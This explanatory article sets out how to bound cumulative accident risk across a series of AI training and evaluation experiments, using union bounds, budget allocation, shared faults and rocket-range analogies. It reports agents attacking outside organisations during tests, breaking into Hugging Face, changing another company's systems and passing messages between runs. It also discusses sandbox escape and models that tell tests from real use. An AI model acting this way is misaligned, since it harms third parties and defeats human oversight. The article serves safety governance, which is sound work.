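# Bounding cumulative risk across a series of AI training and evaluation experiments

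## Why AI experiments carry risk, and the terms for measuring it

Before a company releases a new AI model, it spends months training and testing it. Most of that work is harmless, but some of it can hurt people or damage property outside the laboratory while the work is still going on, as a rocket test or an experiment with a live virus can. A large developer runs many such experiments in a year. Even if each one has only a small chance of causing an accident, the chance that at least one of them does may be large. Bounding cumulative risk means setting a limit on this overall chance and giving reasons to believe that the work stays under it.

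### What happens in training and testing

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer uses the weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights. The first and most expensive stage is the pre-training run, in which a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. Such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. During pre-training the network does little except predict its data, and it normally cannot act on anything outside the run.

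Later stages of training can include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. The score may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs correctly. If the task is to use a computer, the model has to act to earn a score.

A model that can act in this way is an agent. Its developers have connected it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, and it plans and carries out many steps with little supervision. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, identify the ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference from earlier generative models. An agent may run a destructive command that a chatbot could only write.

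Developers and outside testers use dangerous-capability evaluations to learn how much damage a model could do. These test whether the model can, for example, find and exploit security holes, help build a weapon, or copy itself onto other computers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. The paper also warns that evaluations can themselves do harm. In one test of GPT-4, evaluators used it to write deceptive messages to a real worker on the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit. In an extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself could let it spread.

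The usual precaution is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts what the model can affect, for example by cutting off the internet or limiting which files it may change. In a sound sandbox, a model being tested for hacking skill attacks only dummy machines. But a sandbox can also make a test less realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which gives evaluators a reason to make their tests realistic. Doing so tends to require more contact with the outside world.

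Evaluators also sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose. A released model normally refuses many dangerous requests, and filters around it may block others, so a test of the finished product may measure the safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why that ability is hard to measure even without safeguards. Success at a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try the right method. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator who hopes to find abilities before an attacker does therefore needs advantages that the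 attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for the dangerous task.

The system being tested can therefore be more dangerous than the one customers later receive. American agencies recognise this. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) aimed its October 2026 guidance particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

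In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations which its models may have affected. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, and that about half of these reached an outside party.

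### Hazard, risk and severity

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can write working attack code or an unpatched server at the edge of its sandbox. We can identify these hazards without knowing how likely an accident is. Risk is the probability of a stated harm together with its severity, meaning how bad the harm would be.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity hides differences that matter for managing risk. A 1 in 100 chance of a $10,000 clean-up has an expected cost of $100. So does a 1 in a billion chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, but few people would manage the two in the same way. A limit on risk therefore has to specify the harm as well as the probability. Shevlane and colleagues, who were concerned with extreme risks, suggested harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A limit on the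 probability of accidents that large doesn't limit the probability of stolen passwords, or vice versa.

The October 2026 guidance from CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency introduced the term "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it means significant actions by an agent, without instruction from its operator or an adversary, that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Both are useful to record, but they don't measure harm, because an agent can escape its controls without hurting anyone. The definition also excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions, although the owner of a damaged server suffers the same loss in either case. The TechRadar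 piece criticises this omission. For a risk limit, control incidents and near misses are more useful as precursors, which are lesser events on the path to the serious harm.

An experiment is one bounded activity with an AI system, such as a training run or an evaluation run, that someone can decide to start, stop or forbid. A series is all the experiments that one aggregate limit covers, over a stated period and set of organisations. The aggregate limit caps the total risk of the series, while a per-experiment limit caps the risk of each experiment in it.

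### Probability and confidence

People often state a bound on risk using two percentages that are easy to confuse. Suppose a laboratory claims that a certain kind of test run has less than a 1% chance of a sandbox escape. Its evidence is 300 past runs without an escape. If the true chance were exactly 1% on each run, and the runs were independent, the probability of 300 runs without an escape would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore state its 1% bound with 95% confidence.

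If the laboratory had only 30 clean runs, a true escape chance of 1 in 100 would produce that record with probability 0.99³⁰, about 74%, so confidence in the same bound would drop to 26%. The sandbox is identical in both cases, and the real chance of an escape might be one in a million. Confidence is higher after 300 runs only because the laboratory has more evidence.

The 95%, then, describes the method and does not imply a 5% chance of an accident. If laboratories computed many bounds this way, the true probability would exceed the bound in at most about 5% of cases.

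A risk limit that omits the confidence level is easy to satisfy, because the observed accident rate is zero after a single run without an accident. When evidence is thin, developers should claim a weaker bound or leave a wide margin. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) calls for quantitative risk assessment that would reduce both uncertainty and the need for large safety margins. The confidence level also matters in safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that an activity is acceptably safe.

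### What counts as one

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, show how much a measure of risk depends on whether it is based on runs, actions or harms. The institute set agents a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, and Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI went on to attack "real people and organizations". *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, with no resulting harm that investigators could find.

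That is a rate of about 8% per run, or one out of one if the whole test campaign counts as a single trial. The rate per action depends on how many actions the agents took in total. If each run had contained 1,000 actions (an invented figure), the rate would be about 1 in 6,400. If the event of interest is actual harm, the count is zero in every unit. These figures all describe the same tests. The article points out that none of them is a failure rate for released products, because the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

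Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or 1 in 23,501. The Arabic news item relays an article sponsored by a security vendor, so it is not a strong source. The reported rate for the British runs was nearly two thousand times as high, but the comparison means little until someone establishes that an "evaluation" in one count matches a "run" in the other, that the safeguards were similar, and that both parties meant the same thing by an incident. The same item reports that, over four weeks, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests. Measuring accidents per command instead of per request would cut the rate almost tenfold without making anything safer.

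The choice of unit affects a limit just as much. Suppose one week of reinforcement learning is a single training run with 1,000 agent runs and a million actions, and a rule limits the risk of a certain accident to 1 in 10,000 "each". The most risk the whole week may carry is the sum of the separate allowances, so it depends on whether "each" means each training run, each agent run or each action.

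| Unit in the rule | Number in the week | Ceiling for the week at 1 in 10,000 per unit | Limit per unit that holds the week to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agent run | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Action | 1,000,000 | None: the allowances add up to more than certainty | 1 in 10 billion |

The best unit for counting risk depends on what the limit is for. People use a limit to make decisions, so it makes sense to count the things they decide about. Under the American guidance, organisations should start or resume a training run or evaluation only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Leaders can make that judgement for a run or a batch of similar runs, but not for each of a million actions. An automatic monitor that blocks individual commands may well need its own limit per action.

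Even when a risk limit applies to a sensible unit, a developer can evade it by splitting one long run into ten short ones, which gives it ten risk allowances instead of one unless an aggregate limit covers them all. The aggregate limit must also specify a period, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 per month permits about twelve times as much risk over a year as a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 can't be applied until someone has settled which organisations it covers, as well as its unit and period. Five developers that each keep to 1 in 10,000 may together carry a risk of 5 in 10,000. If the limit covers only a developer's own staff and machines, it may also miss tests run by contractors. Tom's Guide reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing firm, gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model then changed another company's systems.

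### Harm during the experiment and harm after release

Cumulative experimental risk covers harm caused by training or testing a model, whether or not the model is ever released. Most public discussion of AI risk concerns models already in use, which might help someone commit fraud, carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Shevlane and colleagues likewise proposed separate risk assessments before training and before deployment, noting that deployment greatly increases a model's exposure to the world.

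Whether harm counts toward an experiment or a release depends on its cause, which may not match when the harm occurs. If an agent copies its weights to an outside server during a test and the copy does damage a year later, the damage counts toward the test. Harm counts toward the release when a criminal exploits a dangerous ability after release that an evaluation missed, even though a poor experiment contributed to the release decision.

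Internal use is harder to classify. Companies often give models to their own staff, for example as coding assistants, before offering them to anyone else. This internal use is an experiment in the sense above if it is a trial with a start, an end and somebody in charge. Open-ended daily use is closer to deployment, and any limit meant to cover it has to include it explicitly.

Barnett and Thiergart give the main reason for treating the earlier period separately. If the worry is human misuse, a developer can in principle train a model, test it thoroughly, and decide not to release it, provided that nobody steals the weights in the meantime. But if a model pursues harmful aims of its own, training it and using it internally could already lead to loss of control. Testing the model only after training, or deciding not to release it, would come too late to prevent that.

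Reducing either kind of risk can also increase the other. Evaluating a model with its safeguards off adds risk now, but it informs a release decision that may affect millions of people. Banning every hazardous test would reduce the experimental risk of testing to zero, but developers would then release their models knowing much less about them.

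## From the risk of one experiment to the risk of a series

Suppose a laboratory believes that one run of a test has a 0.1% chance of causing a sandbox escape. The chance of an escape over a thousand runs depends on how the runs are related. It is easiest to calculate if the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chance of an escape in any other.

### Independent runs

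Call the chance of an accident in one run p. The run ends safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other outcome includes at least one accident, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.1%, the formula gives a chance of at least one escape of about 1% for 10 runs, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The average number of escapes in 1,000 runs is one, but some series would contain two or three, and about 37% would contain none. When the total is small, multiplying p by n gives nearly the same answer, because two escapes in one series are then very unlikely.

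The same formula gives the per-run risk needed to meet a target for the whole series. To keep the chance of any escape across 1,000 independent runs to 1%, the laboratory has to reduce the risk of each run to about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the original figure. This is hard to demonstrate, because establishing a bound that low at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without an escape, compared with 300 for a bound of 1%.

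### The union bound

Real runs are rarely independent, since they often share a model, a sandbox and a team of engineers. The union bound still holds because it does not require independence.

Start with two experiments, A and B. Adding the chance of an accident in A to the chance of an accident in B counts the case where both have accidents twice, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of at least one accident is at most P(A) + P(B). We can add a third experiment by treating "A or B" as a single event and repeating the step, and continue this way for any number of experiments. Mathematicians also call this rule Boole's inequality.

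The rule lets a laboratory turn a limit on total risk into limits on individual experiments. To keep the total risk of 100 experiments within 1%, it can allow each one a risk of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Control engineers do the same for machines that face random disturbances. For example, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces one joint limit with separate limits whose sum stays within it.

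Adding up the risks of individual experiments may lead to more caution than necessary. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) calculates how much more for a planner that steers aircraft and spacecraft. If no two failures can happen together, the sum equals the true risk. If failures are independent, a 1% limit produces a true risk of about 0.99%. The sum overstates the risk most when all the failures coincide. If a 1% limit is divided equally among 100 experiments that either all fail or all succeed, the true risk is only 0.01%, and 99% of the limit goes unused.

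A laboratory could use the product formula instead. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which concerns releasing a new software feature to users in stages, gives each stage a tolerance Δ and requires that 1 minus the product of all the (1 − Δ) terms stay within the overall limit. The paper presents its schedules as less conservative than those based on a union bound. For 100 experiments and a 1% limit, however, the product formula raises each allowance only from 0.01% to 0.01005%. The method also updates its estimates as results arrive, and most of any gain at that level must come from this updating.

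The product formula also needs a stronger assumption than the union bound. Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that the formula holds if each step's risk stays within its allowance given that no earlier step has failed. The union bound needs only each step's overall probability of failure. When the limit is small, the extra half a percent of allowance is hardly worth the stronger assumption.

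The sum of the separate probabilities is also the expected number of experiments that will have an accident, and this too holds however the experiments are related. A cap on the sum therefore limits both the expected number of accidents and the chance of having any. But once the sum reaches 100%, as it does for 1,000 runs at 0.1% each, the union bound no longer limits the chance of an accident.

### Series with no fixed end

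Dividing a limit on total risk by 100 works only if there will be no more than 100 experiments, and a developer seldom knows how many it will run over the next several years. Without a cap on the number of experiments, a fixed limit on each one doesn't bound the total risk. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per run, and every run is at that limit and independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident is 63% after 10,000 runs and over 99% after 50,000.

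*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) applies this argument to ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Someone who accepts a tiny "one-off" risk and survives has the same reason to accept another, and the chance of ruin approaches certainty as the exposures add up. The paper concludes that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion is stronger than the mathematics requires, because the chance of ruin approaches certainty if the exposures continue forever at the same risk, but can stay low if later exposures carry less and less risk.

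One way is to let each experiment use half of what remains of the limit. With a limit of 1%, the first experiment may carry a risk of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125%, and the sum never exceeds 1% however long the series continues. The allowances shrink more slowly if each is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the experiment's position in the series. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) uses schedules of this type, dividing each term by the sum of the infinite series so that the allowances add up to the intended total.

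| Position in the series | Equal split among 100 | Half of what remains | Inverse square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 164 |
| 10th | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 102,400 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10³² | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| 101st | nothing | about 1 in 10³² | about 1 in 1.7 million |

Shrinking allowances keep the total risk bounded only if they shrink quickly enough. If the allowance is 1% for the first experiment, 1/2% for the second, 1/3% for the third, and so on, the total passes 5% by the hundredth experiment and grows without limit.

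Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses in a row and want to limit the chance of even one false alarm. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) explains that splitting the allowance equally requires a known maximum number of tests. A shrinking schedule doesn't, but it leaves little allowance for later tests. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" (alpha is the permitted rate of false alarms) for the point at which the allowances are so small that almost no later test can detect anything. The equivalent for an AI laboratory is a risk limit so low that no experiment in its tenth year could meet it. If models keep becoming more capable, the laboratory would have the least room for hazardous tests when it most needed them.

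Renewing the limit every year avoids this, but the bound then covers only one year at a time. A series held to a 1% risk each year may carry a 39.5% risk over 50 years if the years are independent. Like a limit on each experiment, a limit on each year sets no limit on the total risk of the series.

An experiment should use up its allowance even if it ends without an accident. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes a budget as a pool of wealth from which each test subtracts its allowance, whatever the result. If a laboratory restored the allowance after every run without an accident, it could use its whole 1% on each run, and the chance of at least one accident over 100 independent runs would be 63%.

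A laboratory might have a narrower case for refunding a run if later analysis showed that the run could not have caused the accident, for example because the model lacked the necessary skill. A run that could have caused an accident but happened not to would not qualify. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) reviews a similar adaptive method for statistical tests, which aims to deduct from the budget only for tests that could have produced a false alarm. This method needs independent results, whereas plain subtraction works under any dependence.

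### Equal shares or shares by need

Equal division is attractive because nobody has to justify it. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) uses it in a proposed system for monitoring an AI model after release. The system tracks three sources of risk (the data, the hardware and the model), each with its own ceiling, over T future time steps, so there are 3T ways to breach a ceiling. The equal split allows each combination of source and time step a breach probability of at most δ/(3T), and by the union bound the chance of any breach is then at most δ. With δ at 1% and 100 steps, each share is 0.0033%, or 1 in 30,000.

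If the system may underestimate probabilities by as much as ε, the result requires each estimate to stay below δ/(3T) − ε. In the same example, an error of 1 in 30,000 would reduce this limit to zero, and with 1,000 steps an error of 1 in 300,000 would be enough. Spreading the same risk budget over more steps therefore requires more precise estimates as well as safer operation.

Banerjee and Raju say that the equal split "need not be efficient", and they have not tested the framework on large AI systems. Their theorem bounds the chance that one deployed system breaches a risk ceiling, which may or may not lead to an accident. The same arithmetic would apply to a series of experiments, but a laboratory would have to supply its own reasons for trusting the estimates.

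The inefficiency comes from giving risk allowances to activities that don't benefit from them. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who wants to finish quickly while keeping the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at corners but saves no time on straights, so the driver should keep well clear on the straights and take nearly all of the permitted risk at the corners. In one simulated control problem, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that an equal split of the allowance left the true chance of failure far below the permitted 3%, while an optimised split brought it very close to that limit.

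Whether a laboratory limits only the total risk or also divides that limit equally among its experiments can affect which experiments it is allowed to run. Suppose it plans 90 routine tests with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each and 10 tests with safeguards switched off, with a risk of 1 in 2,000 each. The total risk is 0.09% plus 0.5%, or 0.59%, which is under a limit of 1%. Dividing the limit equally would allow each test a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, which would rule out all ten hazardous tests and leave most of the 1% unused.

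The weakness of allocating by need is that somebody has to judge what each experiment needs. The driver can calculate the time saved at a corner, but a research team asking for half of the year's budget will find it much harder to show what its experiment is worth, and it has a reason to exaggerate. Its risk estimate also matters more, because an estimate that is ten times too low adds little to the total risk when the experiment's share is 1 in 100,000, but a great deal when the share is 0.5%. A sensible compromise is to allocate by need, cap any single experiment's share, and reserve part of the budget for experiments not yet proposed.

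### Accidents with a common cause

So far the union bound and the formula for independent runs have given similar answers. They can differ enormously when runs share a fault.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a sandbox contains a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each run has a 10% chance of an escape, and if it doesn't, no escape is possible. Any single run then has a 1% × 10% = 0.1% chance of an escape, the same as in the first example. The chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1% × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which never exceeds 1%.

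| Runs | At least one escape, independent runs | At least one escape, shared flaw | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 100% |

The expected number of escapes in 100 runs is 0.1 in both cases, so the shared flaw does not make the sandbox safer on average. If the runs are independent, a laboratory that has any escapes will nearly always have just one. With the shared flaw, 99% of laboratories will have none and the rest will have about ten each. The chance of five or more escapes is about 0.98% with the shared flaw, compared with roughly 1 in 14 million with independent runs.

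Whether clustering is good or bad depends on the harm. If the first accident would be an irrecoverable catastrophe, further ones hardly matter, so it is better for the accidents to be concentrated in one unlikely case. But if each escape damages a different company's servers, clustering leaves the expected damage the same and makes the worst case far worse. Ten escapes at once may also overwhelm people who could have coped with them one at a time.

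A laboratory can prevent most of the escapes in a cluster if it runs its tests one at a time, notices the first escape and stops. With the shared flaw, stopping cuts the expected number of escapes in 100 runs from 0.1 to about 0.01. With independent runs, stopping barely helps because a second escape was already unlikely. Stopping also doesn't help if all 100 runs start together, as they may when an evaluation launches hundreds of agents in parallel.

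Shared faults have the opposite effect on safeguards. Li distinguishes systems that fail if any part fails from systems that fail only if every part does. When failures tend to occur together, which is called positive dependence, the first kind of system becomes more reliable and the second kind less. Suppose an escape has to get past both a monitor and a network filter, and each misses 1% of escapes. If their misses are independent, 1 in 10,000 escapes gets through. If both miss the same escapes, 1 in 100 gets through, and the second safeguard adds nothing. A laboratory that treats all its failures as independent may therefore overestimate the risk of its series while badly underestimating the risk of each run.

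A laboratory may be able to measure the dependence between risks and claim a lower total than the union bound gives. Li tried this with a security system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With enough joint data on the two stages, he could prove a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound. With too small a sample, the result was worse than adding the two risks. When he used only separate information about each stage and a limit on their overlap, the average gain was 0.6%.

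For two experiments, adding their risks and subtracting the chance that both fail gives the exact total risk. With three or more, Li shows that subtracting the overlap for every pair gives a lower bound, while a safety claim needs an upper one. Suppose three experiments all fail together with probability 1% and never fail separately. Their risks add up to 3% and the three pairs overlap by 1% each, so subtracting every overlap gives zero, although the true risk is 1%. Li instead subtracts the overlaps only for a set of pairs that links all the experiments without forming a loop. Here that set contains two pairs, so the result is 3% − 2% = 1%, which is correct.

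Most laboratories won't have the data for this, because the accidents are rare and joint accidents are rarer. They would do better to keep the sum of the individual risks as the bound on the series and look separately for faults that could cause several accidents together.

### Experiments that change later experiments

The union bound holds under any dependence between the experiments' outcomes, but the probabilities in it must be those of the series as it will be run. A laboratory can get these wrong by assessing each experiment as if it were the only one.

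Suppose a lab plans 100 runs and estimates a 0.01% chance of an accident in each, assuming that every run starts with a fresh sandbox and a model that has done nothing before. These estimates add up to 1%. But there is actually a 5% chance that the first run leaves a working password for an outside server in a shared folder. If it does, each of the other 99 runs has a 2% chance of finding the password and causing an accident.

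The true chance of an accident in any of those later runs is 5% × 2% + 95% × 0.01%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the laboratory's figure. The chance of at least one accident in the series is about 5.3%, more than five times the supposed ceiling. The union bound still holds, since 5.3% is below the 10.9% that the correct probabilities add up to, but the laboratory applied it to numbers that described 100 separate first runs.

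Runs can influence one another through anything that persists between them, such as a saved file, a retrained model or a message channel like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. An assessor therefore has to consider what each run will inherit. *Generalized Alpha Investing* states the equivalent condition for statistical tests, that each test's error rate must hold given the results of all earlier tests. This condition is weaker than independence because it allows past runs to affect the present one, as long as the present run's risk given those runs stays within the allowance.

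In practice, the laboratory would reassess the risk of the next run after each result and stop if the new estimate exceeded the remaining risk budget. This works for changes the laboratory can see. To account for a password that nobody has noticed, the laboratory has to include the chance that one exists in its estimate, or wipe the shared folder so that the runs are more like the isolated ones it assessed.

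### Whether to count the benefits

An experiment can also make later work safer, for example by revealing a danger in time to fix it. Some people would therefore limit net risk (the risk an experiment adds minus the risk it removes) instead of gross risk (only the risk it adds).

Suppose an evaluation has a 0.1% chance of causing a certain accident. It also has a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that, if undiscovered, has a 10% chance of causing the same accident later. Developers who learn of the flaw fix it half the time. The evaluation then removes 5% × 10% × 50% = 0.25% of risk and adds 0.1%, so it lowers the total by 0.15 percentage points. A gross limit of 0.01% per experiment would forbid the evaluation, even though running it makes the accident less likely overall.

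Each number in that calculation is open to dispute. If developers act on what they learn only one time in ten, perhaps because a release date is near, the evaluation removes only 0.05% and adds more risk than it removes. The same is true if a safer test would have found the flaw in four cases out of five, because only the fifth case counts as a benefit of the risky evaluation. Finding a flaw also counts as a benefit only if the flaw would exist without the experiment. A developer that trains a more dangerous model to study it may discover dangers that the training itself created.

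It also matters what happens if the laboratory does nothing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a pause in scientific research before a period in which new technology could end civilisation. In the model, a pause delays the dangerous period, but people still have to survive it. If AI is similar, refusing an experiment may avoid little risk in the long run, because someone will eventually run it or meet the danger without warning. This argument is weaker if people can use the delay to prepare, for instance by building a better sandbox before running the same test.

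Even where all the premises hold, a net limit doesn't bound the chance of an accident. If 1,000 independent experiments each carry a 1% risk of an accident and each lower the risk of some later activity by 1.1 percentage points, every one passes a net test, yet the chance that at least one causes an accident is over 99.99%. The benefits might justify this, but the experimental risk would not be low. The benefits are also nearly impossible to check, because prevented accidents leave no record and a laboratory can make its own estimate of how many it prevented as high as it needs.

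The people harmed by an experiment may also not be the ones who benefit from it. If an agent escapes during a test and wrecks a hospital's records, the hospital bears the loss, though it had no say in the test. The knowledge gained goes to the developer, which may use it to sell a better product, and to future users who may live somewhere else. A gross limit protects the hospital regardless of how much others expect to gain.

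*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* addresses the wider complaint that strict limits ignore the benefits of experiments. The paper concedes that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might favour looser limits, but it objects to the attitude that every interesting experiment must go ahead, which would make risk analysis "an exercise in justifying this foregone conclusion". It also points out that people can imagine unlikely outcomes, other than the catastrophe itself, that would do great damage. A laboratory that counts speculative benefits should also count speculative harms.

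It is better to consider benefits when choosing the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which people compare only the risk of harm with a threshold and use benefits to help decide how high the threshold should be. There is then a strong case for giving the evaluation that removes 0.25% of risk a large share of the budget, and a society that expects many such evaluations may choose a larger budget, but the 0.1% that the evaluation adds still counts in full.

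### One budget for several laboratories

Because separate limits add up across laboratories, someone must divide the 1% among them to hold the whole group to 1%. If each laboratory stays within its share, the union bound keeps the group's total risk within 1% even if its members use the same contractor or the same faulty sandbox software, although a shared fault would make their accidents more likely to coincide.

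Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, identified a related gap in AI companies' safety policies, which assess one model at a time. She argues that a group of models might exceed a threshold for catastrophic risk even though each is below it. One of her examples is an attacker who combines several models that are safe individually. Dividing a risk budget among laboratories wouldn't deal with this case, because the danger comes from the combination and no laboratory's own figures would include it. Whoever holds a shared budget would have to assess such interactions as well as add up the laboratories' figures.

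The simplest way to divide the risk allowance is to give each laboratory an equal share. But then a small company that runs a few harmless tests gets as much as the largest developer, and a company can gain a larger share by splitting itself in two. If the laboratories instead draw on a common pool as they need it, each has a reason to run its hazardous experiments early, before its competitors use up the allowance.

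*Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) describes another possibility, a market for dividing risk among automated machines. In its example, two drones fight a forest fire, one dropping water and the other observing. Both work better if they fly low, but flying low is dangerous, and the loss of either ends the mission. The human operator fixes the total risk at, say, 0.1%. A program sets a price for risk, and each drone calculates how much it would buy at that price. If the total is more than 0.1%, the program raises the price, and if it is less, the program lowers it. When demand matches supply, the water carrier has most of the risk because flying low improves its work more.

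The method gives the lowest total cost for the group without requiring a central planner to work out every drone's route. It relies on the drones sharing a goal and reporting their demand honestly, which their programmers can guarantee. Competing companies have no common goal, and a laboratory could buy a smaller risk allowance than it needs by understating the danger of its experiments. The highest bidder might also be the company with the most valuable product instead of the one with the most useful safety test. Whoever sells the allowances would receive the payment, while people outside the market might bear the losses from an accident.

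Under any of these schemes, someone other than the laboratories needs to hold the budget, with access to their evidence and the power to refuse an experiment when the budget runs out. A regulator could do this, or a body that the laboratories set up together and can't individually overrule. Neither can bound the risk from a laboratory that stays outside the scheme. If four laboratories share a budget of 1% and a fifth runs experiments with a total risk of 3%, the total risk from all five may be 4%, and cutting the shared budget to zero would still leave 3%.

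## Limits per experiment and per year at rocket ranges and research reactors

American rocket ranges and research reactors set numerical limits both on each experiment and on a total across experiments, and an experiment that would exceed a limit can be refused. A rocket range totals risk over a year, while a reactor totals the physical effects of all the experiments in its core at one time.

### Expected casualties

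US military test ranges and NASA share a safety standard, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023). Its main measure of risk is the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries), which is the average number per launch if the same launch were repeated many times. To calculate it, analysts list the possible accidents, multiply the probability of each by the number of casualties it would cause, and add up the results.

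A supplement to the previous edition, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020), gives the example of a rocket with a 5% chance of failing. Nearly all failures drop debris where nobody lives, and only five kinds of accident hurt anyone.

| Casualties in the accident | Probability, per million launches | Expected casualties, per million launches |
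|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Total | 12.6 | 62 |

The chance of hurting anyone is 12.6 in a million, and the expected number of casualties is 0.000062. A limit on the expected number of casualties also limits the chance of having any, as it does for accidents in a series.

Range safety officers call this figure collective risk. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person becomes a casualty. A range needs to limit both, because a collective risk of 0.0001 could be spread over a city or fall entirely on one person under the flight path. If individual risk is capped at 1 in a million, a collective risk of 0.0001 must be spread over at least 100 people.

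### Limits on a single launch

Commercial launches in the United States need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and reentry licensing now falls under one set of rules, Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 450.101 contains the risk limits. According to eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text as of August 2026, an operator may start a launch only if

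- the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 0.0001, and
- no member of the public has more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty.

People working on neighbouring operations at the site may face more risk, up to 0.0002 expected casualties for the group and a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty for each person. The collective limit excludes people in aircraft, whom the operator protects by closing airspace where the chance of dangerous debris hitting a plane would exceed 1 in a million.

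The collective limit covers three hazards together: falling debris, toxic gas, and blast waves that can break windows far from the launch site. Until 2010, the ranges had a separate limit of 0.00003 for each hazard, or 0.00009 in total, slightly below the combined limit of 0.0001. The FAA later also combined the hazards in its rules for commercial launches, and in the same rule set separate limits for launch and reentry. NASA (2021) explains that range commanders were already regularly accepting a combined risk of 0.00009 to 0.0001, and saw no reason to hold each hazard to a third of the total. With a single limit, a commander can allow more debris risk for a rocket that carries no toxic fuel. Allocating risk by need has the same advantage over equal shares in a series of experiments.

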